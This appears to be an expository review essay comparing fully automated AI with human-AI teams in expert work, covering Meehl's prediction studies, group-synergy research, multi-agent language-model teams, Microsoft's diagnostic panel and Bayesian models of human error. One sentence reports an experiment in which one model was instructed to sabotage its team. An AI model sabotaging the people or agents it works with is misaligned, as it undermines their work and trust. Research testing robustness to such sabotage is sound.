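# Do Fully Automated Systems Outperform Human-Machine Teams in Expert Work?

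## What is being compared

Expert work takes long training or practice to do well. Examples are reading scans, drafting contracts and judging who is safe to release on parole. AI systems can now produce a complete answer to many such tasks. Whoever runs the work can let the system do the task by itself, with nobody exercising judgement on the individual case (full automation, or AI alone), or have a person and the system both shape the result (a human-AI team). The usual reason for preferring the team is that people and machines make different mistakes, so each can catch some of the other's. Whether the team does better than the system alone is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how the comparison is set up.

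The question is older than AI. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, which compared clinicians' judgement with simple formulas. In one such comparison, college counsellors predicted freshmen's grades from test scores, school records, questionnaires and an interview, while an equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The equation roughly matched the counsellors for women and beat them for men. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that there were about 20 such studies in 1954, and that the formula did at least as well as the clinicians in every one. Of the 136 studies in their own later count, 64 favoured the formula, 64 came out about level and 8 favoured the clinician. The hope that a person and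 a machine together would beat either alone came from computing. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, traces it to J.C.R. Licklider's 1960 paper on "man-computer symbiosis", which imagined thinking with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, and to Douglas Engelbart's 1962 plan for "augmenting human intellect" with better tools. Chess players who teamed up with computers later seemed to confirm it.

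### The three arms

To determine whether to keep a person involved, an experiment needs three groups doing the same task: people alone, AI alone, and the team. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that statistically pools earlier experiments, labels their scores H, AI and HAI. Augmentation means the team does better than the person alone (HAI > H). Synergy means the team does better than either the person or the AI alone (HAI > max(H, AI)).

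One of the experiments they pooled shows the difference. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) asked online crowdworkers to tell truthful hotel reviews from fake ones. Each condition had about 25 people, and each person judged 30 reviews. The researchers used a mock AI with preset answers, 22 out of 30 (73%) of them right, but told participants it was 90% accurate. People working alone scored 55%, barely better than chance. People who saw the AI's answers and a note on the kinds of review it tended to get wrong scored 69%.

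The team scored 14 points higher than people alone but 4 points lower than the AI alone, which is augmentation without synergy. A participant who accepted every one of the AI's answers would have outscored the average team member.

Without the AI-alone arm, the study could not show whether the person improves on the AI. The team's 69% beats the 55% for people alone, but the AI might score 60% by itself, in which case the person adds 9 points, or 80%, in which case the person lowers the score by 11. Recruiting more participants would not help, because the study would still not measure the AI's score alone. Leaving out the human-alone arm is a smaller problem, because comparing the team with the AI still tests whether the person adds anything. However, a team could beat the AI and still do worse than the person alone, in which case removing the AI would improve the result.

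The same researchers ran the same design on photographs of birds, again with an AI fixed at 73%. People alone scored 81% and the team scored 90%, which is synergy. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026) also reports synergy. People who managed stock with the help of a language model scored 0.534 on average, against 0.484 for the better of human alone and AI alone, a gain of about 10%. All three arms, including "human alone", had a conventional ordering algorithm to consult, so the result concerns what a person adds to a language model when both already have that tool.

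Most studies don't test the AI by itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to collect experiments with generative AI and obtained 1,955 comparisons between a human-AI team and people alone. Only 171 of these, under 9%, also included a score for the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the experiments that tested the AI alone may differ systematically from the rest.

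A study with three arms can still be an unfair test. Grove and Meehl excluded studies in which the two sides judged different people, and some in which clinicians could reserve judgement on hard cases while the formula had to answer every time. They kept studies that gave the clinician extra information, because that bias favours the clinician and so cannot explain why the clinician fails to win.

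### Who does what

Every human-AI team needs some rule, written or not, for whose answer to use when the human and the AI disagree. The same problem arises when an equation predicts that an applicant will do well in dental school and the dean's committee predicts the opposite, because the school cannot both admit and reject the applicant. Grove and Meehl used this example to answer an old objection to Meehl, that practitioners use both methods and so there is nothing to argue about.

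The phrase "human in the loop" does not specify how a person and a machine work together. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that it mostly makes systems sound safe. They recommend asking whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's, and whether the machine acts unless someone stops it or waits for an instruction. The word "team" is not much more precise. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) sorted 53 papers on human-AI teams into five clusters, and they doubt that findings from one cluster apply to another. Their examples include a person and an AI who check faces at the door of a restricted building, and two people and an AI who fly a reconnaissance mission. Five arrangements between no automation and full automation matter for the question of removing the human.

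In the most studied arrangement, the AI recommends a decision and the person either accepts it or overrides it with their own. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If the human is removed, the recommendation becomes the decision, which eliminates both the overrides that corrected errors and those that introduced them. This arrangement is also the easiest to test because the AI already gives a full answer for every case.

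A human checker reviews work done by the AI, and can be removed from the process gradually. The Utah Department of Commerce describes such a schedule for Legion, whose AI system handles prescription renewals. For the first 250 requests, a licensed physician reviews each case before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the physician and the AI must agree more than 98% of the time. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescription is sent, with a threshold of 99%, and then review a random sample each month. At that last stage, no human judges most of the individual cases, so the system is working alone, under audit. Because the thresholds measure agreement with physicians, the system would score lower if it was right where they were wrong. Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that a second Utah pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health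 writes first prescriptions for acne, also has three stages of physician review.

Legion's system also hands a patient over entirely to a human if the patient shows signs of suicidality, mania or severe side effects, is pregnant, or asks for a human. This is delegation, in which each case goes wholly to the person or wholly to the AI. Removing the human would give the AI exactly the cases its designers thought it should not have, so its record on the cases it kept is a poor guide to how it would do on all cases. The possible gain from delegation can be large. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) covers 3,957 items from safety-related tasks, of which the AI alone got 65.3% right. On a further 12.7%, a committee of unassisted people was right and the AI was wrong. A router that always chose correctly between the AI and the committee would have reached 78.0%. No such router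 exists, and the routing methods in the study did not consistently improve accuracy across tasks.

A person and an AI can also divide the subtasks of a single case between them. Licklider proposed that people set the goals, form the hypotheses and do the evaluation, while the computer does the routine work. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments, out of more than a hundred, that fixed such a division in advance. If the human is removed from such a team, the AI must take over work it has never done, so there may be no AI-alone score to compare with until someone builds a system that can do the whole job.

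The newest arrangement is human direction of AI agents, which are programs that carry out long chains of actions such as searching the web, running code and writing documents. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade an agent's autonomy by the user's role. An operator plans and calls on the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. The agent has more autonomy when the user is an approver, and the most when the user is an observer. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from ability, so a very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action. When the human is taken out of this arrangement, someone still gives the initial instruction, but nobody edits the plan, answers the agent's questions or notices when it is stuck repeating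 the same search.

### Expert and capability-critical work

Trained people do expert work measurably better than untrained people, and this is a better sign of expert work than credentials are. In the studies that Grove and Meehl pooled, neither experience nor years of professional schooling made much difference to how well people did against the formulas. The crowdworkers who sorted hotel reviews were not doing expert work, so their 69% is limited evidence about doctors or lawyers.

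Some expert work is also capability-critical, meaning that the outcome depends on the best skill available and a small loss of skill has serious consequences. Finding early tumours on scans is capability-critical because the best reader will see some that a good reader misses. Renewing a stable patient's prescription is not, even though it may require a licensed physician, because most competent physicians would make the same decision. A four-point drop in accuracy matters little when classifying hotel reviews, but in a cancer clinic it means wrong results for four more patients in every hundred.

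For capability-critical work, augmentation is too low a standard. A hospital that could use an AI scoring 73% on its own gains nothing from learning that AI help raised its staff's score from 55% to 69%. As Vaccaro and colleagues point out, augmentation remains the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, because a person will be involved anyway and the only open question is whether the AI helps.

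### What counts as better

Studies usually compare average accuracy, and formulas won by that measure. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, argues that Meehl's result depends on this measure and holds where there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the data, and decisions matter only on average. Much expert work does not meet these conditions, and a different measure can reverse the ranking.

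Rare, severe errors show most clearly how the more accurate system can do more harm. Suppose that over a thousand cases the AI alone makes 20 mistakes, 19 of which cause one unit of harm each and one of which causes 100, while a team makes 30 mistakes that cause one unit each. The AI is more accurate, but it causes 119 units of harm and the team causes 30. Vaccaro and colleagues make the same point about radiology and bail decisions, and suggest scores that weight each error by its expected harm. This argument favors teams only if people catch the severe errors, which can't be determined from accuracy alone.

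Cost and time usually favor full automation. Meehl once estimated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least twelve times as much as having a supervised clerk apply a formula, and he and Grove thought it fair to count ties in accuracy as wins for the formula. Reviewing decisions before they take effect also delays them, which is one reason to check them afterwards instead.

Average accuracy also depends on the mix of cases tested. In the bird experiment, the mock AI was right on 95% of ordinary images but confused two species of woodpecker four times out of five. People could tell the woodpeckers apart without help, but those who saw only the AI's answer trusted it and did significantly worse on them. Adding a note about the weakness restored accuracy. If the test had contained only the ordinary images, the AI alone would have scored 95% and would probably have beaten the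 unaided people instead of losing to them. The researchers could write the note because they had planted the weakness themselves. When cases are new to everyone, nobody knows the AI's accuracy in advance, and a person has to notice without a warning that something is wrong.

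## Specialist teams and star performers: what research on human groups shows

A common argument for keeping people involved is based on how human organisations work. Hospitals, law firms and laboratories put specialists into teams because a good team outperforms even a brilliant individual. An AI system working alone is like a brilliant individual, so it should also do better in a team, and people are the obvious teammates.

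Research on human groups supports human-machine teams only if teams outperform their best member, not just their average one, because an organisation with a star performer can let the star do the job alone. The human must also contribute something that another machine could not. Otherwise, the research would favour teams but give no reason to put a person on them.

### Weak and strong synergy

Psychologists who study groups call it weak synergy when a group does better than its average member and strong synergy when it does better than its best one (Meslec, Curşeu and colleagues, 2014, *When None of Us Perform Better than All of Us Together*). The previous section called strong synergy simply "synergy". The team's 69% in the hotel-review experiment counts only as weak synergy, because it beat the 64% average of people alone and the AI alone but not the better of the two.

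Human groups often struggle to reach even the lower standard. Meslec and colleagues gave 146 Romanian students the Winter Survival exercise, in which people imagine they have survived a plane crash in northern Canada and rank 12 items by how much each would help them stay alive. The students did this first alone and then in 48 groups of about three. The researchers scored each ranking by how close it came to an expert ranking. The groups did about as well as their average member (0.2 points lower) but 5.5 points worse than their best member. The best members averaged 21.5 points.

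Telling groups to rely on their best member did not fix this. The researchers told some groups to agree on every item, and others to find their most capable member and improve on that person's answer. Groups told to find their best member still scored 6.2 points below that person. The groups that came closest, at 3.7 points below, had read how ants reinforce the trail of whichever ant has found food, and had worked out their own rule from the story. Overall, groups using the best-member rule did not do significantly better than groups using the agreement rule.

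Process loss is the gap between what a team's members could achieve together and what the team achieves. Meslec and colleagues mention unequal participation and loafing as causes. A group can also lose points because the person who is right fails to persuade the others, or because nobody knows who is right.

Part of the 5.5 points comes from hindsight, though, because the highest of three scores on a single test is partly luck, and no group can know in advance which member will be lucky. An organisation choosing between a human-AI team and an AI alone, by contrast, can learn over thousands of cases which member is reliably better, so failing to beat that member is a real loss.

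### Which tasks favour groups

Whether a group beats its best member depends heavily on the task. For *The Task Space*, a paper in *Management Science*, Xinlan Emily Hu and colleagues recruited 1,231 people to do 20 tasks, either alone or in groups of three or six. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, teams ranged from trailing the strongest individual by a factor of three to beating them by 60%. Larger groups had an advantage on only some tasks.

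Hu and colleagues described every task by the same 24 features and used them to predict where teams would win. Broad categories such as "creative work" predicted this less well, since teams won at some creative tasks and lost at others. Teams were good at making words out of a set of letters and poor at writing and choosing a slogan for a product. The two tasks differed in whether people could check an answer. If one member finds a word, the others can immediately see that it is valid, so the group benefits from whoever is best at that moment. A slogan has no such test, so the group has to argue about it.

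The advantage of working in a group also depends on the complexity of the task. In Almaatouq and colleagues' *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (2021), individuals and groups worked on problems of varying complexity. On the complex problems, groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one, but on the simple problems they were neither. Efficiency here depends on both the quality of a solution and the time it takes, so the result is a reason to use a group when time is short. It does not show that the group finds a better answer than its best member would with more time. An AI usually works much faster than a person, so adding a human is unlikely to give it this benefit.

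Both findings weaken the analogy when the work is expert judgement. A radiologist who is right about a faint shadow on a scan often cannot prove it at the time, because only a biopsy or a later scan can confirm it. The team then has to decide whom to believe, as with the slogan. In other expert work, an answer is easy to check once found, such as a mathematical proof in a formal language or a program with a good set of tests. Teams should do well at such work, but software can do much of the checking, so the second member need not be a person.

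### When a weaker partner helps

When two people judge the same case, the better one gains from the partnership only if the other is good enough. *Optimally Interacting Minds* (Bahrami, Olsen and colleagues, 2010), a well-known study of vision, gives a formula for how good the other must be. In the experiment, pairs of people judged which of two brief displays contained a patch with slightly stronger contrast than the rest. Each person answered alone first. If they disagreed, they talked it over and gave a joint answer.

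The formula comes from a model in which each person perceives the true difference between the displays, *d*, plus some random error. The difference is positive if the target is in the second display and negative if it is in the first. The typical size of the error (its standard deviation) is σ₁ for one person and σ₂ for the other. A person's sensitivity is *s* = 1/σ, so people with smaller errors are more sensitive.

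Neither person can hand over a raw perception, but each can say how sure they are. The model assumes that this confidence equals the perceived difference divided by the person's own noise. The pair adds the two confidences and picks the display that the total favours. The total has an average of *d*(*s*₁ + *s*₂). Each confidence carries random error of size 1, and if the two errors are independent, their sum has size √2. Dividing the one by the other gives the sensitivity of the pair:

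*s*(pair) = (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2

If *s*₁ is the better member's sensitivity and *s*₂ is the weaker member's, the pair beats the better member when (*s*₁ + *s*₂) / √2 > *s*₁. This simplifies to *s*₂ > (√2 − 1) × *s*₁, so the weaker member needs more than about 41% of the better member's sensitivity.

If two people have sensitivities of 1.0 and 0.8, their sensitivity as a pair is 1.8 / 1.414 = 1.27, which is higher than either person's alone. If their sensitivities are 1.0 and 0.3, the pair's is 1.3 / 1.414 = 0.92, which is lower than the stronger member's. When the target is just clear enough for the stronger member to be right 84% of the time, the first pair is right 90% of the time and the second 82%. In the experiment, pairs with similar eyesight did better than their better member, while pairs with very different eyesight did worse than theirs.

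The weaker partner does perceive something useful, and a pair that weighted each perception by its reliability would reach √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is never below the better member. For the pair with 1.0 and 0.3, that comes to 1.04. The pair gets only 0.92, which is worse than the better member alone. The shortfall from 1.04 is process loss, and it occurs because the pair gives two equally confident statements equal weight even though one comes from a much noisier observer.

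The formula applies only to two-choice questions and assumes independent errors, so the gain shrinks when both members rely on the same evidence. Within those limits, it gives a rough estimate of how accurate a person must be to improve on the AI alone. If all the questions are equally hard and the AI is right 90% of the time, the person must be right about 70% of the time when working alone. If the AI is right 99% of the time, the person must be right about 83% of the time.

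In the hotel review task, which had two choices, people were 55% accurate and the AI was 73% accurate, which means that the people had about a fifth of the AI's sensitivity. The formula predicts that a team with this gap would score 70%, below the AI alone, and the actual team scored 69%. The close match is partly luck, since people couldn't discuss the reviews with the mock AI, but a team would be expected to score between its two members when their skills differ that much.

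### An AI in place of a human colleague

Specialists work together partly because, as a field grows, each expert masters a smaller part of it and has to combine that knowledge with what others know. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the burden of knowledge. *The Cybernetic Teammate* (Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues, 2025) cites Jones and tests whether an AI could supply the knowledge an expert lacks.

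Their experiment ran at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024, as a series of one-day online workshops. The company normally develops new products in small teams of research and development (R&D) and commercial staff. The researchers randomly assigned 776 professionals to work either alone or in a two-person team with one member from each side, and either with or without generative AI. Each person or team had to propose a solution to a real need of their business unit.

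Individuals with AI produced work of about the same quality as two-person teams without it. Without AI, R&D staff tended to suggest technical solutions and commercial staff commercial ones, but with AI, both groups proposed balanced solutions. The AI seems to have provided the knowledge that a colleague from the other department would normally bring.

This is evidence that one of the two specialists can be a machine. The experiment had no AI-alone arm, so it does not show whether both can be.

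The executives also said that human teams struggled to find times when both functions could meet, and that cultural differences between the functions got in the way. An AI partner avoids most of these process losses but can introduce others. Dell'Acqua and colleagues describe an earlier laboratory study in which the AI was better than people at the specific task, yet the whole team's performance declined, with less trust and more coordination failures. Because such losses come from combining people and machines, they don't support adding a person to a machine that works well alone.

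### Teams made only of machines

If teams are valuable in themselves, several AI systems could form one. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested such teams with the methods psychologists use on people. They put four language models in a team without assigning roles. Each model first gave its own opinion, then the team discussed the problem for four rounds, and a majority vote of their final answers decided the result.

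Some of the tasks closely resembled the Winter Survival exercise. In one setup, the researchers gave a single model the experts' reasoning about every item, making it the team's expert. They then compared the team's ranking with the one this model produced alone. On Lost at Sea, the team's error was 56% larger than the expert's. Telling the whole team which model was the expert did not help, as the error was then 59% larger. On a similar task set on the Moon, the team's error was 79% larger without that information and 82% larger with it.

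The transcripts suggest that the teams fell short because the other models considered the expert's views but tended to compromise rather than defer. In one exchange, the expert declined to move a portable heater up the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side of the Moon in spacesuits that manage temperature. Another model agreed that these were valid points, then proposed eighth place as a compromise. On two of the three tasks of this kind, teams that compromised more did significantly worse, and teams that deferred to the expert did better. The shortfall also grew as the researchers enlarged the team from two models to eight.

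Earlier studies cited by Pappu and colleagues found that human groups do reach the expert's level once they know who the expert is. This would favour human teams, but the models in the survival tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, were small and are now old. The students in the Winter Survival exercise also fell short of their best member, though nobody had told them who it was. The models' habit of compromise also had a benefit, since the team's result hardly suffered when the researchers instructed one model to sabotage the team.

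Pappu and colleagues then gave teams of stronger models, some of which included GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. The paper's most prominent result is that teams fell between 6.3% and 41.1% short of their "expert" on these tests. The "expert" score is what a team would get if it answered correctly whenever at least one of its four models did. No team or single model can be expected to reach that score, so the best single model is a more useful comparison.

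| Test | Best single model | Team | Team told who is strongest on each question | Perfect choice of member |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86.0% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78.0% | 76.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 52.0% | 51.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29.0% | 28.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63.0% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

By that standard, the teams scored half a point to two points below their best member on four tests, which is too little to mean much with 100 questions. On the mathematics test they did clearly worse, by 10.5 points. So the teams did not achieve strong synergy, but they came much closer to it than one would conclude from the figure of 41.1%.

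Teams that were told who was strongest beat the best single model on four tests out of five, by as much as 8 points. The members together knew more than any one of them, but without this help they couldn't tell whose answer to trust. The researchers could tell them only because they had already scored every model on every question, which no one can do for a team working on a new problem. For the same reason, a perfect router between people and an AI, as in the safety tasks of the previous section, can't be achieved in practice.

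Pappu and colleagues conclude that teams of models need explicit roles, and that human oversight will probably remain essential where the stakes are high. Their results support the conclusion about roles better than the one about oversight. No people took part in the experiments, so they don't show that a human overseer would choose the right answer more often than the models did.

### Microsoft's panel of doctors

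*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft system for medical diagnosis in which a single language model plays five doctors with explicit roles. One keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diseases and updates it after each finding. Another picks the tests that would best distinguish between them. A third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, a fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and a fifth checks the work for consistency. The panel then agrees on whether to ask a question, order a test or give a diagnosis.

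The researchers tried the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. It started with only two or three sentences about the patient. A separate model held the full file and released a finding only in response to a specific question or test order. Another model judged whether the final diagnosis was close enough to the published one to lead to the same treatment. The researchers also estimated what the tests would have cost.

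OpenAI's o3 model, working alone from a short prompt, diagnosed 78.6% of the cases correctly and ordered tests costing $7,850 per case. The same model playing the panel got 81.9% right at $4,735 per case, though only the saving was statistically significant. The most accurate version ran several panels in parallel and had another panel choose among their diagnoses. It got 85.5% right at $7,184 per case, a significant improvement in accuracy over o3 alone. Weaker models gained more accuracy from the panel, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 percentage points.

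One case shows how the roles helped. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. The model working alone settled on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have taken something poisonous in the hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the answer with a blood test, at a total cost of $795.

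All five doctors are the same model and know the same things, so the improvement comes from how the work is organised, in particular from having one role argue against the leading diagnosis and another track the cost. It cannot come from pooling the knowledge of different specialists, which is the usual explanation of why human teams do well.

*Science* published a later version of the study on 22 October 2026, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). The gain from the panel still varied a good deal with the model. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that on the difficult cases, the panel raised GPT-5's score of 78.9% by a little over four points and GPT-5.5's from about 72% to almost 87%. The panel barely changed either model's accuracy on a separate set of emergency cases. Those cases were more typical of everyday practice, so the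 result fits the finding that human groups gain on complex problems but not on simple ones.

Microsoft also compared the system with doctors, which is much less informative about teams. In the 2025 version, 21 doctors (17 in primary care and four hospital generalists) with a median of 12 years' experience got 19.9% of the cases right. The researchers told them not to use search engines, language models or other online sources, since the original cases are on the internet. In their normal work, doctors can look things up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives newer figures of 22% for doctors without references, 36% for doctors with textbooks and online references, and 83% for the system. On the emergency cases, the doctors scored 47% and the system 80%.

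These tests compared individual doctors with a machine system that worked as a team. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should be compared with one physician or with a whole hospital team of generalists and specialists, but they tested it only against individual physicians. They also did not test a doctor working with the system. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to the system and researchers will compare its assessments with those that physicians make independently. As described, that study will not show whether physicians and the system do better together.

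The test is also limited because the journal chose hard, instructive cases, and none of the patients is healthy or has a harmless complaint. It therefore cannot show how often the panel would diagnose a rare disease in someone who does not have one. A doctor's second opinion might help catch such errors, but these scores do not measure that.

### What the analogy supports

Human teams do well when their members know different things, when the weaker members are not too far behind the stronger ones, and when the team has a way to settle on the right answer. Human specialists and language models can both bring different knowledge to a team. Specialists gain it almost automatically through separate training, which makes it easy to credit the benefit to people. Among models, the gap between the best single model and the perfect choice of member shows that they know different things, and they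 can also be close in skill. Teams of models are currently weakest at coordination, and Microsoft's panel suggests that assigned roles can help without adding a person.

The analogy also misdescribes an AI working alone, because a human star usually excels in only one field. Nori and colleagues point out that medicine divides its work between generalists and specialists because no one can master the whole subject, and that language models combine a generalist's breadth with much of a specialist's depth. A cardiologist needs a neurologist's help because cardiologists have not studied neurology as deeply. A model that has learned from the literature of both fields needs either specialist less, at least for knowledge found in that literature.

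A person can still belong on the team if they meet the same conditions as any other member. A doctor who has examined the patient may have noticed something that is missing from the file, which no number of models reading that file could supply. If the doctor has only the same file as the model, they have to interpret it better in at least some cases, and the team has to be able to recognise those cases.

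## Models of accuracy: when a human adds information and when a human adds error

A person working with an AI has some knowledge that the AI lacks, but also makes mistakes in using its advice. Mathematical models of human-AI teams quantify both effects, and can be used to derive conditions under which a team is more accurate than the AI alone. These models depend on assumptions about how people reason, which only experiments can check.

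### New information and misuse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person who has some information, receives an AI's recommendation and then makes a decision. For squared error and several other common measures, they prove that

gain from the AI's advice = value of the AI's new information − loss from misusing it

The gain from the AI's advice is how much it reduces the person's average error. The value of the new information is how much an ideal reasoner would reduce that error by adding the advice to what the person already knew. The loss from misuse is the average distance between the ideal reasoner's decision and the person's. If the loss from misuse exceeds the value of the new information, the person does worse with the AI than without it.

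This equation is a test of augmentation. For the comparison with the AI alone, the same algebra gives

team's gain over the AI alone = value of the human's new information − loss from misuse

The loss from misuse is the same in both equations. A person improves on the AI only if they gain more accuracy from knowing things the AI doesn't than they lose from errors in combining that knowledge with the AI's output.

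New information from a human can be very useful even when neither the human nor the AI looks useful alone. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the people who have it and 1% of those who don't. In a population of a million, the AI flags 700 of the 1,000 ill people and 9,990 healthy ones, so someone it flags has only a 6.5% chance of being ill. If the doctor's errors are independent of the AI's, 490 ill people and about 100 healthy ones are flagged by both, and someone in this group has an 83.1% chance of being ill. A hospital that treats only likely cases would therefore treat only the people flagged by both.

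The jump from 6.5% to 83.1% requires the doctor and the AI to make errors independently. If both mistake the same harmless shadows for tumours, the second flag adds little information and the chance of a tumour stays near 6.5%. Requiring two flags also leaves 510 of the 1,000 ill people untreated.

At the other extreme, an AI trained on the same X-rays that an expert reads may score well on its own, yet the AI and the expert may add almost nothing to each other's judgement. Their separate benchmark scores don't show how much each adds to the other. Guo, Hartline and colleagues (2024), in *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration*, propose a way to measure this from data. They calculate how well an ideal statistical decision-maker would do with only the AI's predictions, then add people's decisions as further evidence and see how much the score improves. The improvement measures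 the information in people's decisions that was missing from the AI's predictions.

They used the same method to see which clues people miss when judging whether a video is a deepfake. Of all the clues, the AI used a flickering face best and unaided people used it worst. People who saw the AI's predictions used this clue somewhat better, but still much less well than the AI did.

### Counting the same evidence twice

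One common kind of misuse is correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same evidence. Professional radiologists did this in a 2023 experiment, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023). Amin and colleagues work out how much it reduces accuracy.

In this model, the person and the AI both estimate an unknown number, such as the severity of a disease. The world contains a large pool of equally informative clues. Each side sees some of them and reports their average, whose precision is proportional to the number of clues seen. If *t*₀ is the precision of what everyone knows beforehand, *t*ₕ that of the human's clues and *t*ₐ that of the AI's clues, the expected squared error is 1/(*t*₀ + *t*ₕ) for the human alone and 1/(*t*₀ + *t*ₐ) for the AI alone.

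Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. A person with correlation neglect ignores it. They weight the prior knowledge, their own estimate and the AI's estimate by *t*₀, *t*ₕ and *t*ₐ, and divide by the total, *T* = *t*₀ + *t*ₕ + *t*ₐ. These would be the right weights if the two estimates shared no clues, and the expected error would be 1/*T*. Because they do share clues, their errors tend to point the same way. The covariance between the two errors is λ/*t*ₕ, and in the squared error it appears twice, multiplied by both weights:

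team's error = (*t*₀ + *t*ₕ + *t*ₐ + 2 × *t*ₕ × *t*ₐ × λ/*t*ₕ) / *T*² = 1/*T* + 2λ*t*ₐ/*T*²

The last term is the extra error from overlap.

The table compares three AIs of increasing strength, assuming *t*₀ = *t*ₕ = 1, λ = 0.67 and a human with 100 clues. The perfect combiner receives the same two estimates but allows correctly for the overlap.

| AI's precision (*t*ₐ) | Human alone | AI alone | Team with correlation neglect | Perfect combiner |
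| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.510 | 0.487 |
| 1.0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| 1.4 | 0.500 | 0.417 | 0.456 | 0.415 |

The weakest AI has 40 clues, 27 of which the human already has. The other 13 would cut the human's error from 0.500 to 0.487 if used properly. But double counting the 27 adds more error than the 13 would remove, so the human is more accurate without the AI. The middle AI has 33 new clues, and the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. The strongest AI alone is more accurate than the human or the team.

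Advice starts to help the human when *t*ₐ exceeds (*t*₀ + *t*ₕ)(2λ − 1), which is 0.68 here. The AI alone beats the team when 2λ*t*ₐ(*t*₀ + *t*ₐ) exceeds *t*ₕ*T*, which happens when *t*ₐ is above about 1.10. So the AI has to be about 10% more precise than the person before removing the person improves the result.

The range in which the team wins depends on the overlap. If less than half of the AI's clues are familiar to the human, even a weak AI helps, and at an overlap of 0.45 the team stays ahead until the AI's precision reaches about 1.55. If the overlap is above 0.75 (for these values of *t*₀ and *t*ₕ), the team never wins. The human alone is then the best choice until the AI becomes more precise than the human, after which the AI alone is best.

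### Why automation eventually wins in this model

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation is inevitable as AI improves, unless people get better at using it. They attribute this entirely to misuse, because a perfect combiner never does worse for having a second opinion. That is correct, but the perfect combiner in the last row of the table does only slightly better than the AI alone, scoring 0.415 against 0.417. Removing all the human's mistakes would stop the person from adding error, but the result would not be much better than the AI's.

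The person has so little to add because the overlap is a fixed share of the AI's clues, so it grows as the AI becomes more precise. At a precision of 0.4, the AI has 27 of the human's 100 clues. At 1.0 it has 67, and at 1.4 it has 94. Even if used perfectly, the remaining six reduce the AI's error by only about 0.002, whereas double counting the shared clues adds about 0.042. Training people to allow for the overlap would help much more with the AI at a precision of 1.0, where it would reduce the team's error from 0.482 to 0.455.

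The prediction that automation always wins depends on three assumptions, one of which is that the overlap stays fixed as the AI improves. Amin and colleagues justify this by assuming that each new AI draws more clues at random from the same accessible pool, such as written records, so the share that the person already knows stays constant. But this also means the pool can run out. If the records held only 100 clues, 67 of them known to the doctor, the AI could never exceed a precision of 1.0 and the team would stay ahead. The doctor's other 33 clues might come from examining the patient, and the AI couldn't use them until somebody recorded them. Automation is inevitable only where the AI can eventually obtain nearly everything the person knows.

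The model also assumes that the person never learns. With enough feedback, a doctor might notice that the AI often agrees with them because both relied on the same test result, and give that agreement less weight. This would raise the precision at which automation becomes the better choice.

The third assumption is that human skill is fixed, and relaxing it tends to weaken the case for including a person. In the example, if the human's precision fell from 1 to 0.8 and nothing else changed, the AI would overtake the team at about 0.85 instead of 1.10. Two other models give reasons to expect such a fall. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats the AI's help as a direct substitute for effort, so more help means less practice and lower skill in the long run. In *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), people rely on the AI more when assisted work seems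 to go better, and their skill decays as they practise less. Two people who start out almost alike can end up at very different skill levels. A more capable AI makes the lower level more likely, because relying on it looks like a good choice for longer.

### No rule for combining opinions is always safe

The perfect combiner needs to know how much the human's information overlaps with the machine's, and usually nobody knows this. In *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) ask what a team can guarantee when it has only each member's stated probability. They assume that the members are calibrated, meaning, for example, that 90% of the patients to whom a doctor gives a 90% chance of illness are ill.

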